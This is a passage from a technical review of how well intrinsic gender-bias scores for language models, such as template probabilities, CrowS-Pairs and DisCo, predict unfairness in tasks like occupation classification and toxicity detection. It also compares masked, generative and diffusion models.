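| Template score of Kurita and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| StereoSet | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| AUL | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| AULA | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the template score is not an accurate measure of gender bias. However, their experiment changed how often the text mentions men, and dividing by the prior is meant to remove that influence. If the correction works, the score should hardly respond to the share of male sentences. When they put neutral occupations into "[MASK] is a [OCCUPATION]", the uncorrected probability of "he" rose with the share of male sentences, and with an equal mixture "he" and "she" each had a probability of almost 0.5. The template therefore tracked the share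 of male sentences well without the correction and poorly with it.

The correlations are also imprecise. With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant, and only one of the 20 in the table does. The measures rank in nearly the same order in all four columns, so their ranking is somewhat more credible than any single correlation.

A fair test of the LPBS would have to vary how often the text mentions men overall separately from how much the share of men differs between occupations. The 2021 experiment by Schröder and colleagues did this for cosine measures, using 11 values for the average probability of a male pronoun and six for its spread across occupations. WEAT scores changed with the spread but not with the average. If the LPBS works as intended, it should also change only with the spread, while the raw pronoun ratio should change with both.

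## Whether the scores predict unfair behaviour in applications

A recruitment company that plans to sort applications with BERT could run a template test before it builds anything. The test takes minutes, needs no labelled applications and would cover every later use of the same model. This convenience is the main practical argument for intrinsic measures, and it depends on three premises:

1. The pretrained model associates some words, such as "surgeon", more strongly with one group, and the score measures this association.
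2. Fine-tuning the model for a task leaves the association in place.
3. The fine-tuned model relies on the association when it makes decisions about people.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that biases carry over from pretraining to tasks. The hypothesis leads to two separate predictions. The first is that models with higher scores should treat people less equally, which would help a company choose between models. The second is that, within one model, professions with larger template gaps should also have larger gaps on the task, which would help the company identify which applicants are at risk.

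### Measuring unfairness on a task

For BiasInBios, published in 2019, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues searched web pages for lines that start with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. A classifier reads each biography without its first sentence and predicts the occupation. For an occupation $y$, the gap is the difference in how often it recognises women and men who really have that job:

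$$\mathrm{gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y,\ \text{she}) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y,\ \text{he})$$

A plain average over occupations can hide unequal treatment. If the classifier recognises female nurses 15 points more often than male nurses, and female surgeons 15 points less often than male surgeons, the average gap is zero. Webster and colleagues therefore fit a line to the gaps against the share of women in each occupation, and report its slope. A slope of 0.29 means that when the share of women rises by ten points, the gap shifts by about three points in women's favour. They also warn that collecting the biographies automatically left errors in the occupation labels.

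This research often uses two other tasks. In coreference resolution, a program identifies whom a pronoun refers to, and a biased program links "she" to the nurse and "he" to the farmer regardless of the rest of the sentence. In the sentence-similarity test, a program rates how similar "A nurse is walking" is to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking", and the two ratings should be equal.

### The earliest evidence for a link

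In the paper that introduced the LPBS, Kurita and colleagues also tested whether bias in BERT affected a task. They used GAP, a set of 8,908 pronoun–name pairs from Wikipedia, in which a program decides whether a pronoun refers to one of two named people or to neither. They trained a small classifier on BERT's vectors for the pronoun and the two names. In the training data, about 10% of the pronouns of each gender referred to neither person. The classifier gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones, a significant difference.

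Kurita and colleagues then sorted the texts into 20 topics and calculated an LPBS for each topic from its 15 most typical words. The more strongly BERT associated a text's topics with men, the more likely the classifier was to connect a female pronoun with neither person. The rank correlation was 0.207 ($p = 4 \times 10^{-11}$). The p-value is so small because the training data contain 1,000 female pronouns. The correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks, so they overstate it when they call the two "highly correlated". They also report it only for female pronouns. If texts on typically male topics, such as sport, are harder for the classifier in general, male pronouns would show the same pattern, and the result would have little to do with gender.

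Delobelle and colleagues compared several intrinsic scores with BiasInBios across five models: two sizes of BERT, a multilingual BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa Base. Most of the correlations were negative, and some were strong. The researchers consider negative values unsurprising because a higher BiasInBios score means more bias. But DisCo and CrowS-Pairs scores also rise with bias, so for them a negative correlation means models with worse intrinsic scores tended to be fairer on the task.

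Five models are too few to show whether the scores predict unfair behaviour. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and an observed correlation of zero is compatible with any true value between about −0.88 and 0.88. Because several intrinsic scores are compared, one or two strong correlations can easily arise by chance. Delobelle and colleagues nevertheless recommend the word-vector test of Tan and Celis, partly because it correlated well with BiasInBios, but they also advise researchers to test for bias in the task itself.

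Webster and colleagues published figures for six versions of BERT and ALBERT that allow a similar comparison. Correlating their two DisCo scores with their three task measures gives six correlations, of which four are negative and the other two are below 0.1. Only the correlation between DisCo with nouns and the biography slope, at −0.83, is large enough to be significant with six models. Because it is one of six tests, it is weak evidence of an inverse relationship, and the figures give no evidence of a positive one.

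### Correlations across larger sets of models

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) got around the shortage of models by making their own. They raised or lowered the bias in two kinds of word embedding, word2vec and fastText, either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart. After each change, they recorded the WEAT score and trained a program for coreference resolution or hate-speech detection on the embedding. They trained hundreds of these programs in English and Spanish.

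Only coreference resolution with word2vec showed a clear link, a moderate positive correlation. The same task with fastText showed none. In English hate-speech detection, the scores correlated with the share of hateful tweets that the program found, positively when the researchers had moved the vectors and negatively when they had changed the training text. In Spanish, gender-bias scores had no positive correlation with the task under any condition.

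The programs could not alter the embeddings during training, so the associations WEAT measured were still present when the programs made their decisions. Fine-tuning therefore cannot explain why WEAT scores failed to predict unfair behaviour. Either WEAT measured the wrong thing or the programs made little use of what it measured. However, the study did not include masked language models, and WEAT has other weaknesses.

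Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, did test a template score based on the one by Kurita and colleagues. Their 19 models included masked ones, such as BERT and ALBERT, and generative ones, such as GPT-2. For each model they calculated how much the template score varied between groups, and how much the results on a task varied between the same kinds of group. These are the correlations between the two across models:

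| Task measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in detecting toxic comments | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| False alarms in detecting hate speech | 0.10 | 0.73 | −0.38 |
| Toxicity of generated text | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.53 |
| Sentiment of generated text | 0.54 | 0.30 | −0.58 |

Seven of the 12 correlations are negative. For race, the score predicts false alarms in detecting hate speech quite well, but its correlation with false alarms in the very similar task of detecting toxic comments is negative. A user would have to run the task measure first to find out whether the score predicts it. The design also ignores which group the bias is against. A model that associates one religion with unpleasant words and wrongly flags comments about another has a high variance on both measures, so it would count as evidence that the score works.

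Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested only masked models. They took seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT and used methods for reducing bias to make three variants of each, for a total of 28 models. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Their inference test is the kind described earlier, in which the right answer is always "neutral".

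| Task | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasInBios | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Inference | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Only the correlations of 0.53 and 0.30 are significant. A $\tau$ of 0.53 means that the measures order about 77% of pairs of models the same way, which would be useful. For BiasInBios, the task closest to a real decision about people, none of the three scores ranks the models better than chance. The tests also overstate significance, because four variants of the same model are not four independent observations. Kaneko and colleagues expected the scores to agree better with the tasks when measured after fine-tuning, but only three of the nine correlations improved. They recommend against approving a model for use on intrinsic scores alone.

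### Does a better match between score and task help?

Defenders of intrinsic measures can reply that these studies often compare different things. A score for pleasant and unpleasant words, for example, has no obvious connection with how a program resolves pronouns. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the work of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with word lists taken from the task data. The correlations with coreference resolution became moderate to high, but those with hate-speech detection stayed close to zero. On the coreference test, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had a difference of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, so a score of zero does not show that unfairness is gone, even when the scores correlate with it.

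Cao and colleagues also tried to align the measures. When they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in a cosine score with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender. For detecting toxic comments, it rose only from −0.12 to 0.04. Restricting StereoSet and a measure of stereotypes in generated text to the same four ethnic groups raised their correlation from −0.18 to 0.08, still indistinguishable from zero.

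Alignment can also produce a correlation that does not generalise. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with task measures when both came from the same dataset. The correlation disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the intrinsic measure came from a different dataset. As the match gets closer, the intrinsic measure becomes more like a test of the task itself, so using it instead of such a test saves less work.

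### Lowering the score and checking the task

If the association causes unfair decisions, a method that removes it should make the decisions fairer. Webster and colleagues tried two methods on BERT Large and ALBERT Large. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which they hoped would weaken associations between words. They applied it in an extra phase of training. Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence that contains a gendered word, with "woman" in place of "man" and so on, and they trained new models from scratch on the enlarged text. In the table, zero is the ideal value on every measure:

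| Model | DisCo, names | DisCo, nouns | Coreference | Similarity | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| BERT Large, dropout | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| BERT Large, augmentation | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| ALBERT Large | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| ALBERT Large, dropout | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| ALBERT Large, augmentation | 3.7 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

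Whether a task measure fell depended on the task, not on whether DisCo had gone up or down. Two of the three task measures fell in all four altered models. DisCo also fell in the two altered versions of BERT, which alone would partly support the hypothesis, but DisCo with names rose in ALBERT under both methods. The third measure, the biography slope, did not fall in any of the four models, even when dropout cut DisCo with names by four fifths.

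The augmentation results also show how much the scores depend on the choice of words. The augmentation method used the same list of gendered nouns as DisCo with nouns, so that score fell almost to zero, while the score with names barely changed. Webster and colleagues note that the tasks that improved most also rely on this list.

They offer a reason why the biography result persisted. A model with no concept of gender would score zero on DisCo, coreference and similarity. But BiasInBios requires a model to recognise women and men equally well, and if people write differently about female and male surgeons, the model may need to encode that difference. Removing gender from the model could then leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

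Kaneko and colleagues found a similar split across their 21 altered models. The methods generally lowered all three intrinsic scores and the bias in sentence similarity, but bias tended to rise on BiasInBios and in the inference test.

### What fine-tuning does to the association

Kaneko and colleagues saved copies of two models every 500 steps of fine-tuning. Bias on all three tasks increased during training, in both the original and the altered models. They attribute the increase to the task data, which mention men more often than women. The imbalance is largest in the inference data, smaller in the biographies and smallest in the similarity data, and the number of models whose bias increased follows the same order. But the three datasets also rank in that order by size, from 392,700 examples to 5,700, so longer training could explain the pattern equally well.

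Steed and colleagues ran the most direct test of the hypothesis with the LPBS. They measured the score for RoBERTa Base on the 28 occupations of BiasInBios, then fine-tuned the model on biographies without pronouns. Across occupations, the template gap correlated with the gap on the task at 0.43 (p = 0.022). This is better evidence for a link than Kurita and colleagues' correlation, but both gaps could follow the share of women in each occupation, which shapes both the pretraining text and the biographies.

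To separate these explanations, they changed the model before fine-tuning. They added random noise to its word vectors, removed gender information from them, or replaced all the model's weights with random ones, which erased its pretraining. The template scores changed drastically, but the gaps on the task hardly changed. The gaps for the model without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93 with those for the normal model, although its overall accuracy was lower (80.4% against 86.3%). Even with gender information removed, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

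A regression over all these versions gives the size of each influence. For occupation $y$, model version $m$ and template $s$,

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{she}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{he}}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{LPBS}_{m,y,s} + \beta_2\,\pi_y + f_s + c_m$$

where TPR is the share of people in the occupation whom the classifier recognises, $\pi_y$ is the share of women among the biographies, and $f_s$ and $c_m$ absorb general differences between templates and between models. A change of 0.3 in the LPBS went with a change of 0.5% in the ratio on the left. A 10% rise in the share of women went with a change of 6.5%.

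Fine-tuning does not always erase what a model learned in pretraining. Steed and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to detect toxic comments after deleting every comment that mentioned groups such as gay people or Muslims. The model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, which it could only have learned in pretraining. When the model was not pretrained, deleting these comments did remove the pattern. Balancing the numbers of women and men in the biographies left the gaps almost unchanged, so those numbers do not account for everything a model learns from the task data.

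Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, also found that the effects of earlier training can survive later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on group words, then fine-tuned it again on new examples without the penalty. On test sentences about 25 groups, the total difference in false-alarm rates was 10.0, compared with 17.7 when the first round also had no penalty. This supports the premise that fine-tuning can preserve a change. But the penalty acts on the model's decisions, and Jin and colleagues did not measure a template score, so their result gives no reason to think that the LPBS would detect the change.

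These experiments suggest that associations from pretraining matter most where the task data provide little or no information. A classifier trained on a quarter of a million labelled biographies learns from them which kinds of people are surgeons, whatever associations it had from pretraining. Those associations are more likely to persist when the dataset is small or never mentions a group.

### Newer tests with prompts

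Recent tests use generative models, which people usually adapt with written prompts. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so the premise about fine-tuning does not apply. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) summarises the literature as finding that bias scores are weakly linked to unfair behaviour in applications under fine-tuning and more strongly linked under prompting.

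The strongest results come from Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*. They gave four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose it for a male pronoun than for a female one, first from its next-word predictions and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 in every model. But both used the same sentences and tested the same choice, so this is close to testing the same task twice. The correlation also reflects only the pattern across occupations, not the size of the bias. In the larger Llama model, prompting reduced the average size of the bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, although the pattern persisted.

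*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured association and decisions with different tasks and found no such link. It asked eight chat models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to guess the schooling of people with Chilean surnames. The models gave upper-class surnames up to 62 percentage points more probability of a prestigious education than common ones. They then scored invented applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed. In five models, the surname's effect on scores was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no model clearly favoured the upper-class names. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.201 (p = 0.633).

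Eight models were too few to reveal a moderate correlation, and there was hardly any unfairness to predict. Gemini's result is more informative, because it had the largest association but almost no effect on decisions. One likely reason these findings differ from those of Sivakumar and colleagues is the amount of evidence in the input. Each applicant's file contained four relevant qualifications, whereas half of the pronoun sentences were ambiguous and gave the model only the stereotype to go on. In the smaller Llama model under prompting, the bias was 48.7% on ambiguous sentences and 7.3% on the others.

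### Scores as descriptions

An intrinsic score can be useful even if it predicts nothing about a task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to test models, but still consider it a good way to describe bias in human writing. Historians and sociologists want to know what a body of text associates with women, regardless of any application. Masked-word probabilities may also suit this purpose, because they followed the known bias of the training text fairly well in experiments by Schröder and colleagues.

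The same defence applies to the model itself. If a program uses BERT to suggest missing words, the model's predictions are the program's output. Steed and colleagues also regard stereotypes inside a model as harmful, even when they do not affect a later classifier.

However, a score meant only to describe the model must still be accurate. A score that changes sign when "is" becomes "was", or stays almost the same when the sentence names a different group, is no better as a description of the model than as a forecast. Nor is a descriptive score enough for the recruitment company, which needs to compare error rates between groups on its own task, using examples labelled with both the right answer and the group. Producing such examples takes a lot of work. To compare hate speech against women and men, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to label the targets of 10,000 tweets by hand.

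## Comparing the gaps with those of generative models

Comparing a bias score for BERT with one for GPT-2 or Llama requires a measurement that means the same thing in both kinds of model. The first obstacle is word order. In "[MASK] is a doctor", a masked language model uses the profession to predict the pronoun, but a generative model cannot, because the profession comes after it.

### Three substitutes for a masked probability

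The simplest solution to this is to put the profession first, in a prefix such as "The doctor said that", and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word.

Another way is to compare the log probabilities of two complete sentences, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". *MASCRDM* (2026), which describes a system for detecting compliance risks during training, does this for CrowS-Pairs and reports the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence scores higher. Unlike the original CrowS-Pairs formula, this score includes the probability of the words that identify the group. A model that treated "John" and "Shaniqua" alike in every other respect would still give the sentence about John a higher score, because "John" is the more probable name. Leaving out the name's own probability would remove this advantage.

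Finally, the researcher can have the model write text and count the results, for example how many of 100 stories about a doctor have a woman as the main character. This comes closest to what users see, but the count also depends on how the program picks words. The program raises the ratio between two next-word probabilities to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a setting called temperature. If "he" is twice as probable as "she", then "he" accounts for 67% of the choices between the two pronouns at a temperature of 1 and 80% at 0.5. A program that always takes the most probable word would never write "she" in this case. Counts also have a sampling error of about nine percentage points either way for 100 stories.

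### One template, several numbers

Suppose that a generative model gives these invented probabilities for the two versions of "[MASK] is a doctor":

| | "He" | "She" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun as the first word | 0.020 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| "is a" after the pronoun | 0.012 | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| "doctor" after "is a" | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.5 |
| Whole sentence | 0.00000144 | 0.00000040 | 3.6 |

If a masked model had learned the same joint distribution over sentences, its pronoun ratio would also be 3.6, because

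$$\frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{[MASK] is a doctor})}{P(\text{she} \mid \text{[MASK] is a doctor})} = \frac{P(\text{he is a doctor})}{P(\text{she is a doctor})}$$

The ratio of 1.5 for "doctor" would then match the corrected ratio behind the LPBS, and the product of the first two factors, 2.4, would match the prior. In theory, then, whole-sentence likelihoods carry over well.

The gaps of real masked models need not match those of generative models, since a masked model's separate predictions may be inconsistent with one another. The priors are also hard to compare, because "[MASK] is a [MASK]" leaves room for exactly one token after "a", whereas the probability of "He is a" covers every continuation, including "He is a very good doctor". Husse and Spitz therefore calculated the LPBS only for BERT, noting that its extension to generative models "is not straightforward".

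The next-word method differs more from the masked probability because it needs a different sentence. In "[MASK] is a doctor", the pronoun can only refer to the doctor, but if "The doctor said that she" continues with "should rest", "she" probably refers to the patient.

Chat training adds another difference, because a chat model may reply that it can't tell the doctor's gender, or write "they". Suppose 90 of 100 answers avoid the question, eight contain "he" and two contain "she". "He" leads by four to one among the answers that choose a gender, but by only six percentage points among all the answers. Neither figure corresponds to a masked probability, and a researcher has to decide which one to call the gap.

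### Templates and natural sentences in GPT-2

Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, applied the next-word method to GPT-2 in four sizes. They put professions into 17 templates, such as "The [PROFESSION] said that". For comparison, they took sentences about 893 professions from Wikipedia and shortened them into prompts that a pronoun can follow. One begins "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing" and ends with "where". Their gap is the absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she". To see how much of it came from the profession, they replaced the profession with "person" or deleted it:

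| GPT-2 version | Templates | Templates, "person" | Templates, deleted | Natural sentences | Natural sentences, "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.173 | 0.120 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Small | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Medium | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Large | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.050 |

The gaps were 0.142 to 0.175 in templates and 0.038 to 0.060 in natural sentences. When "person" replaced the profession, 56% to 77% of the template gap remained, so most of that gap seems to be a general preference for "he", which the LPBS is meant to remove. GPT-2 showed this preference without any prompt, as male pronouns were the most probable at the start of a text in all four sizes, followed by gender-neutral and then female pronouns.

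The table also shows why a generative model has no obvious prior. For the small version, a researcher could subtract the gap with "person" (0.126), which gives a corrected gap of 0.038, or the gap with the profession deleted (0.048), which gives 0.116. The word "person" has associations of its own, and deleting the profession leaves "The said that", which is ungrammatical.

Alnegheimish and colleagues propose testing with natural sentences instead, because short templates may give the model too little context to respond to the profession. Their results support this only in part. In the medium and large versions, replacing the profession in natural sentences did not shrink the gap. But these sentences still describe the job, so the test can't separate the effect of the profession from the general preference. Alnegheimish and colleagues also measured how strongly the model's output responds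 to each input token. The profession had more influence in the templates than in the natural sentences, although influence in a longer sentence is spread over more words.

The smaller gaps in natural sentences may have a simpler cause. The difference between two probabilities can be large only if at least one of them is large, and many words other than pronouns can follow "where". The templates show how much this matters:

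| Template | Gap | "he" divided by "she" |
|---|---|---|
| "The [PROFESSION] wanted that" | 0.006 | 1.98 |
| "The [PROFESSION] said that" | 0.064 | 2.62 |
| "The [PROFESSION] yelled that" | 0.100 | 2.27 |
| "The [PROFESSION] yelled because" | 0.136 | 2.18 |
| "The [PROFESSION] slept because" | 0.132 | 1.90 |
| "The [PROFESSION] drove because" | 0.266 | 4.00 |

"Wanted that" and "slept because" have almost the same ratio, but the gap is 22 times as large for "slept because". A pronoun is a natural next word after "slept because" but an awkward one after "wanted that". "Yelled because" has a larger gap than "yelled that" but a smaller ratio, so the two measures rank these templates in opposite order of bias.

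The gap ranges from 0.006 to 0.266 across the 17 templates, but varies by only 0.033 across the four model sizes, about an eighth as much. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of the template, because the figure for each size is an average over templates, and averages vary less than single values. Still, anyone who compared one template in BERT with another in GPT-2 could easily mistake a difference in wording for a difference between the models. A similar mistake is possible when two papers use the same sentence but one reports a ratio and the other a difference.

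### Sentences that should favour neither pronoun

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, scored whole sentences with 28 generative models. They wanted sentences whose words have no connection with gender, so they measured how much more each word $w$ occurs near "she" than near "he" in the Pile, a large public collection of training text:

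$$\delta(w) = \log\frac{P(w, \text{she})}{P(w)\,P(\text{she})} - \log\frac{P(w, \text{he})}{P(w)\,P(\text{he})}$$

They selected 500 words with a $\delta$ close to zero and had ChatGPT write sentences using them. Each sentence has a male and a female version, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They also took sentences about occupations from two older datasets, WinoBias and Winogender, and removed those with gendered words. A model counts as neutral on a pair if it makes neither version more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

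The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. On the shortest generated sentences, a stricter limit on gendered words changed the share of neutral pairs by at most 1.33 points. Belem and colleagues conclude that bias does not come only from gendered words in the sentence.

They expected a fair model to be neutral because the words are equally associated with both genders, but a $\delta$ of zero does not imply this. In the formula, $P(w)$ cancels, and what remains is zero when

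$$\frac{P(w, \text{she})}{P(w, \text{he})} = \frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})}$$

The selection of words corrects for "he" being more common overall than "she", but the score does not. If "he" is twice as common in the text, a selected word occurs near "he" twice as often as near "she". A model that reproduced the text faithfully would then tend to prefer the male version by about two to one and fail the test.

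A general lead of "he" would explain a steady preference for male versions. The actual results are less regular. This table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model favoured the female version minus the percentage in which it favoured the male one:

| Model | Shortest generated sentences | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | +21 | −55 |
| MPT 30B | +58 | −72 |
| OLMo 7B | +48 | −72 |
| OPT 6.7B | −51 | −62 |
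| Llama-2 70B | −27 | −65 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 | −63 |

All the models leaned male on sentences about occupations, but three of these six leaned female on the generated sentences. Belem and colleagues looked for a pattern in the sentences that would explain these preferences and found none. MPT 30B leaned in opposite directions on the two datasets, so a paper that tested it on only one would get the direction of its bias wrong for the other.

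### BERT, GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM on the same vector tests

Comparing vectors by cosine similarity avoids the problem of the missing mask, since both kinds of model compute a vector for every token. Besides their experiments with word lists, Husse and Spitz ran these tests on BERT and on three generative models. They used the vector of the inserted word, the vector of the whole sentence, and a method that averages the effect over natural sentences from Reddit:

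| Test and method | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupations, word vector | 1.03 | 0.15 | 0.88 | −0.09 |
| Gender and occupations, sentence vector | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.29 | −0.29 |
| Gender and occupations, Reddit sentences | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Gender, career and family, word vector | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Gender, career and family, sentence vector | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
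| Flowers and insects, word vector | 1.08 | 0.74 | 1.26 | 0.16 |

On occupations, BERT scores higher than OPT with word vectors (1.03 against 0.88) but much lower with sentence vectors (0.48 against 1.29). On career and family, still using word vectors, OPT scores far higher than BERT. Whether BERT is more or less biased than OPT therefore depends on the type of vector and the choice of gender and work test.

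BLOOM scores very low on gender bias, but the measure probably fails to pick up associations in BLOOM's vectors, since it also finds no significant preference for flowers over insects with word vectors. GPT-2's low gender scores are more informative, because its score for flowers is 0.74. However, Husse and Spitz got very different results for GPT-2 from those Tan and Celis had published for the same method. On a test about mental and physical illness, Tan and Celis reported an effect size of 0.77, while Husse and Spitz got −0.90. Husse and Spitz suspect that the templates or the model version caused the difference.

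A row of the table can also compare different kinds of vectors under the same name. In a template such as "[WORD] is here", BERT's vector for the word depends on the rest of the sentence, but a generative model's does not. To represent the whole sentence, Husse and Spitz used the vector of the opening marker in BERT and that of the last token in the generative models, the only one in those models that reflects the full sentence.

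### Models trained on the same text

BERT and GPT-2 also differ in training text, size and age, so even a perfect measure could not show whether a gap between them came from the way they predict words. *Seq vs Seq* removes most of these differences by pairing masked and generative models that share data, design and training procedure, in sizes from 17 million to one billion parameters. The paired models differ only in the direction of the context and the prediction task.

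The comparison of gender bias used a subset of Winogender sentences balanced between male and female stereotypes. Masked and generative models chose a male, female or neutral pronoun for each sentence. The masked models chose neutral pronouns much more often than the generative ones. Both kinds leaned towards male pronouns, the generative models slightly more. Male pronouns became steadily rarer as the generative models increased in size, but the masked models showed no such clear trend.

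This is the best evidence so far that the kind of model itself affects the gap, but the two kinds were scored differently. The researchers had the masked models fill in a mask. For the generative models, they compared complete sentences and chose the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is per token. Only the generative models' scores therefore include a pronoun's effect on every later word.

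Winogender also has a harder task, in which the model decides whom the pronoun refers to. On the same subset, the masked model with 400 million parameters was right for 69.2% of both the female and the male sentences. Its generative counterpart was right for 51.7% of the female sentences and 54.2% of the male ones. This difference of 2.5 points is smaller than the standard error of either figure, and a model that guesses would score about 50% for both genders. The masked model is therefore better at the task, but these results don't show which model is fairer.

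Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of model in an application, the detection of toxic comments. This avoids the problem of comparing probabilities, because every model ends up giving the same two labels. The table compares BERT with the generative model Qwen3-4B on one set of comments. The first three measures add up how far each group's rate lies from the average, and the last shows how much a prediction changes when another group replaces the one in the comment. Lower is fairer throughout:

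| Measure | Bias type | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Race | 2.05 | 0.60 |
| | Gender | 3.30 | 0.00 |
| | Religion | 18.07 | 17.40 |
| False alarms | Race | 0.50 | 7.13 |
| | Gender | 0.03 | 1.40 |
| | Religion | 5.77 | 21.07 |
| Missed toxic comments | Race | 10.04 | 13.25 |
| | Gender | 11.98 | 3.71 |
| | Religion | 30.90 | 5.17 |
| Change after swapping groups | Race | 3.17 | 2.55 |
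| | Gender | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| | Religion | 1.27 | 3.32 |

Each model is fairer in six of the 12 rows. BERT's false alarms are more evenly spread in all three categories, and Qwen3-4B has smaller differences in accuracy. Based on this table, a forum worried about silencing Muslim users would choose BERT, while one worried about leaving some religious groups exposed to abuse would choose Qwen. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on labelled comments but only prompted Qwen, so the table compares two ways of building a filter as much as two kinds of model.

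Shrestha and colleagues also applied their templates for personality traits to the generative model Llama 3.1-8B. They replaced the LPBS with the loss for the whole sentence, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. They report medium to large effects, from 0.15 to 0.26, against newer pronouns such as "xe". But the loss is not corrected for the prior, so a rare pronoun raises it in any sentence, whatever the trait. The masked models' gaps were calculated after dividing by the prior, which removes this effect, so the two sets of results measure different things even though they use the same sentences.

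### A masked model that writes stories

Diffusion language models combine features of masked and generative models. LLaDA and Dream learn to predict masked tokens, as BERT does, but they write whole texts by starting from a row of masks and filling them in over several steps. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) could therefore compare a masked probability with sampled text within a single model.

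Researchers had LLaDA write stories about people in 60 occupations. While every position was still masked, they looked up the probabilities of female and male pronouns at the position where the first pronoun was most likely to appear. For one story prompt about a manager, 66% of the probability was on female pronouns, but only 21% of the stories finished with LLaDA's standard settings had a female manager.

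The cause is the order in which LLaDA fills the masks. At each step it draws a candidate token for every masked position, keeps the candidates with the highest probability and masks the others again. Suppose "he" has a probability of 60% at some position and "she" 40%. If LLaDA draws "she", it is less likely to keep the candidate because the probability is lower, so the position often gets another draw. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds in favour of the more probable pronoun by about 2.3, which reduces the probability of "she" from 40% to 22%.

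That effect alone would have produced more female managers, because the female pronouns started ahead. The reversal needs a second effect, which comes from the words LLaDA writes before it settles on a pronoun. Che and colleagues demonstrated it with partly written stories about occupations for which the two genders had started out about equal. They had the model finish all of the stories in random order. Men were 69% of the main characters when the model had begun by filling the positions it was most confident about, and 49% when it had begun in random order. Speeding up the standard method from one token per step to four raised the share of men in such occupations from 55% to 80%.

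When the researchers sampled one token at a time, without favouring probable candidates, the share of women in the stories closely followed the masked probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across prompts. Masked probabilities can therefore describe the model well but still be a poor guide to the text that users get.

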